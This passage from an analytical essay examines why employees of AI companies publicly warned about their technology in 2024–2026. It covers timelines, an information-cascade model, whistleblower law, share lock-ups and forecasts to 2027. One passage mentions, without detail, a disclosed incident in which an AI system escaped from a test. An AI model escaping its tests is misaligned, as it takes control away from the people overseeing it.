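|---|---|---|
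| 4 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | −777 |
| 9 February 2026 | Sharma resigns from Anthropic | −162 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic describes what Mythos can do | −105 |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development worldwide | −47 |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | +7 |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger and Marks support him | +49 |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development | +53 |
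| 24 November 2026 | Anonymous sources describe unreleased models | +126 |

The incident cannot explain the earlier warnings, because Kokotajlo, Leike and the Right to Warn signatories spoke two years before it. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had left with public warnings within one week in February 2026.

It may explain why warnings became more frequent. Of the eleven entries in the table of employee warnings, four date from the 27 months before the disclosure and seven from the four months after it, a rise from about one every seven months to almost two a month. Reporters were paying more attention by then, so the true increase is probably smaller. Models were also improving, and some staff may have been worried before July. According to IBTimes UK, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew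 at the laboratories began to shift in June because of what internal tests showed. If his acquaintances are typical, secrecy explains the change of mood, and the incident only gave staff an occasion to speak.

The incident probably changed the audience more than it changed the insiders. Once an AI system has escaped from a test, a person who warns of such escapes risks less ridicule (R falls in the cost model) and is more likely to be believed (q rises). Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, more because of electricity bills than fear of extinction, so Coxon reached people who already distrusted the industry.

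Executives' statements have no simple relationship to those of their staff. Anthropic called for a pause mechanism nearly eight weeks before the employees' petition, which asked for something similar, but Coxon resigned four days before Amodei published his essay. Staff also accused their bosses of gambling with people's lives, so they were not merely repeating them.

Colleagues' example has the best evidence in September, when Benton followed Hubinger and Marks in supporting Coxon and called his account "broadly accurate". But this makes the number of voices a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Suppose that insiders decide one after another whether to sign a letter, that danger and safety are equally likely at the outset, and that each insider's private evidence points the right way 60% of the time. The first two find worrying evidence and sign. If the third finds reassuring evidence,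 the odds of danger are still:

(0.6/0.4)² × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5 to 1

The third should therefore sign despite their own evidence, and so should everyone after them. A letter with a thousand names might then reflect only two people's evidence. Economists call this an information cascade, and Lichtenberg offers it as one explanation of Coxon's reach. Real insiders talk to each other and can explain their reasons, which weakens the effect. A cascade can start as easily from a true warning as from a false one.

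### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The explanations differ most in their predictions for what happens if the insiders' circumstances change. In 2027, a law might protect AI whistleblowers, outside evaluators might work inside the companies, and staff might sell their shares. In the forecasts below, a critic is a current or former employee who says publicly, under their own name, that their company's technology or conduct is dangerous. Each forecast is wrong if the opposite happens by 31 December 2027.

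| Explanation | If a protection law passes | If outside evaluators work inside | If staff can sell shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | No effect | Evaluators publish the first account of most new dangers | No effect |
| Secrecy | At least one employee's report to the government about an unreleased model becomes public | Anonymous leaks about unreleased models become rarer than in late 2026 | No effect |
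| University employment | No effect | Evaluators see more danger in the same test results than staff do | Staff who have sold criticise more than staff who have not |
| Career security | Most new critics still have their jobs when they speak | Fewer staff resign in order to warn | Critics increase faster at Anthropic than at OpenAI |
| Commercial motive | Companies fight protection for specific disclosures but endorse general alarm | Evaluators find less danger than the companies describe | Alarm from shareholders peaks just before they can sell |
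| Incidents and example | Most critics speak within eight weeks of a disclosed incident or a well-known resignation | The same | The same |

The forecast about incidents could come true by chance. Its eight-week period is slightly longer than the gap between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation, and three incidents spread over the year would cover 24 of the 52 weeks. If such periods cover half the year and 20 critics speak, chance alone would put about ten of them inside the periods, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Fifteen would therefore be reasonable support for the forecast, but weaker support if the critics were copying each other.

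A law protecting AI whistleblowers is possible but far from certain. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in September, and it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress must pass every year. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is too few to override a veto on their own, and Trump has suggested that he doesn't want new AI rules.

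A whistleblower law that works might reduce the number of public warnings, since people who can safely tell a regulator have less reason to tell a newspaper. The forecast for career security is therefore about whether critics keep their jobs, not how many critics there are. Warnings surged in 2026 after California's SB 53 took effect, but that offers little guidance because the law covers so few employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who could qualify.

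Outside evaluators would provide the clearest test of several explanations, because they would see the same models as the staff without depending on sales. OpenAI has promised to bring in assessors, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent reviews. But evaluators with access to unreleased models would become technical insiders, and a strict confidentiality agreement could silence them. The forecasts in that column apply only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find.

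The dates of Anthropic's share sales can help test whether insiders' warnings are advertising. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, 19 November 2026. More become saleable in stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The largest stage, which may release up to three billion shares, comes no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or about mid-May 2027. The seven co-founders must keep most of their shares for a year, as Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports. If their warnings are advertising, they should be strongest in the autumn of 2027, as that year ends.

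If career security makes insiders more likely to warn, Anthropic should have more critics after May than before. But an incident in June would produce critics everywhere, so a fair count would subtract the rise at OpenAI from the rise at Anthropic. A study of toxicologists would likewise subtract the change among university recruits.

This works only if OpenAI's staff cannot also sell freely by then, and a difference of one or two critics could easily be chance. The effect may also come late, because after the early sales most Anthropic staff must fix the number, price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many 60 days ahead. An employee who wants to sell before criticising may have to wait until late summer 2027.
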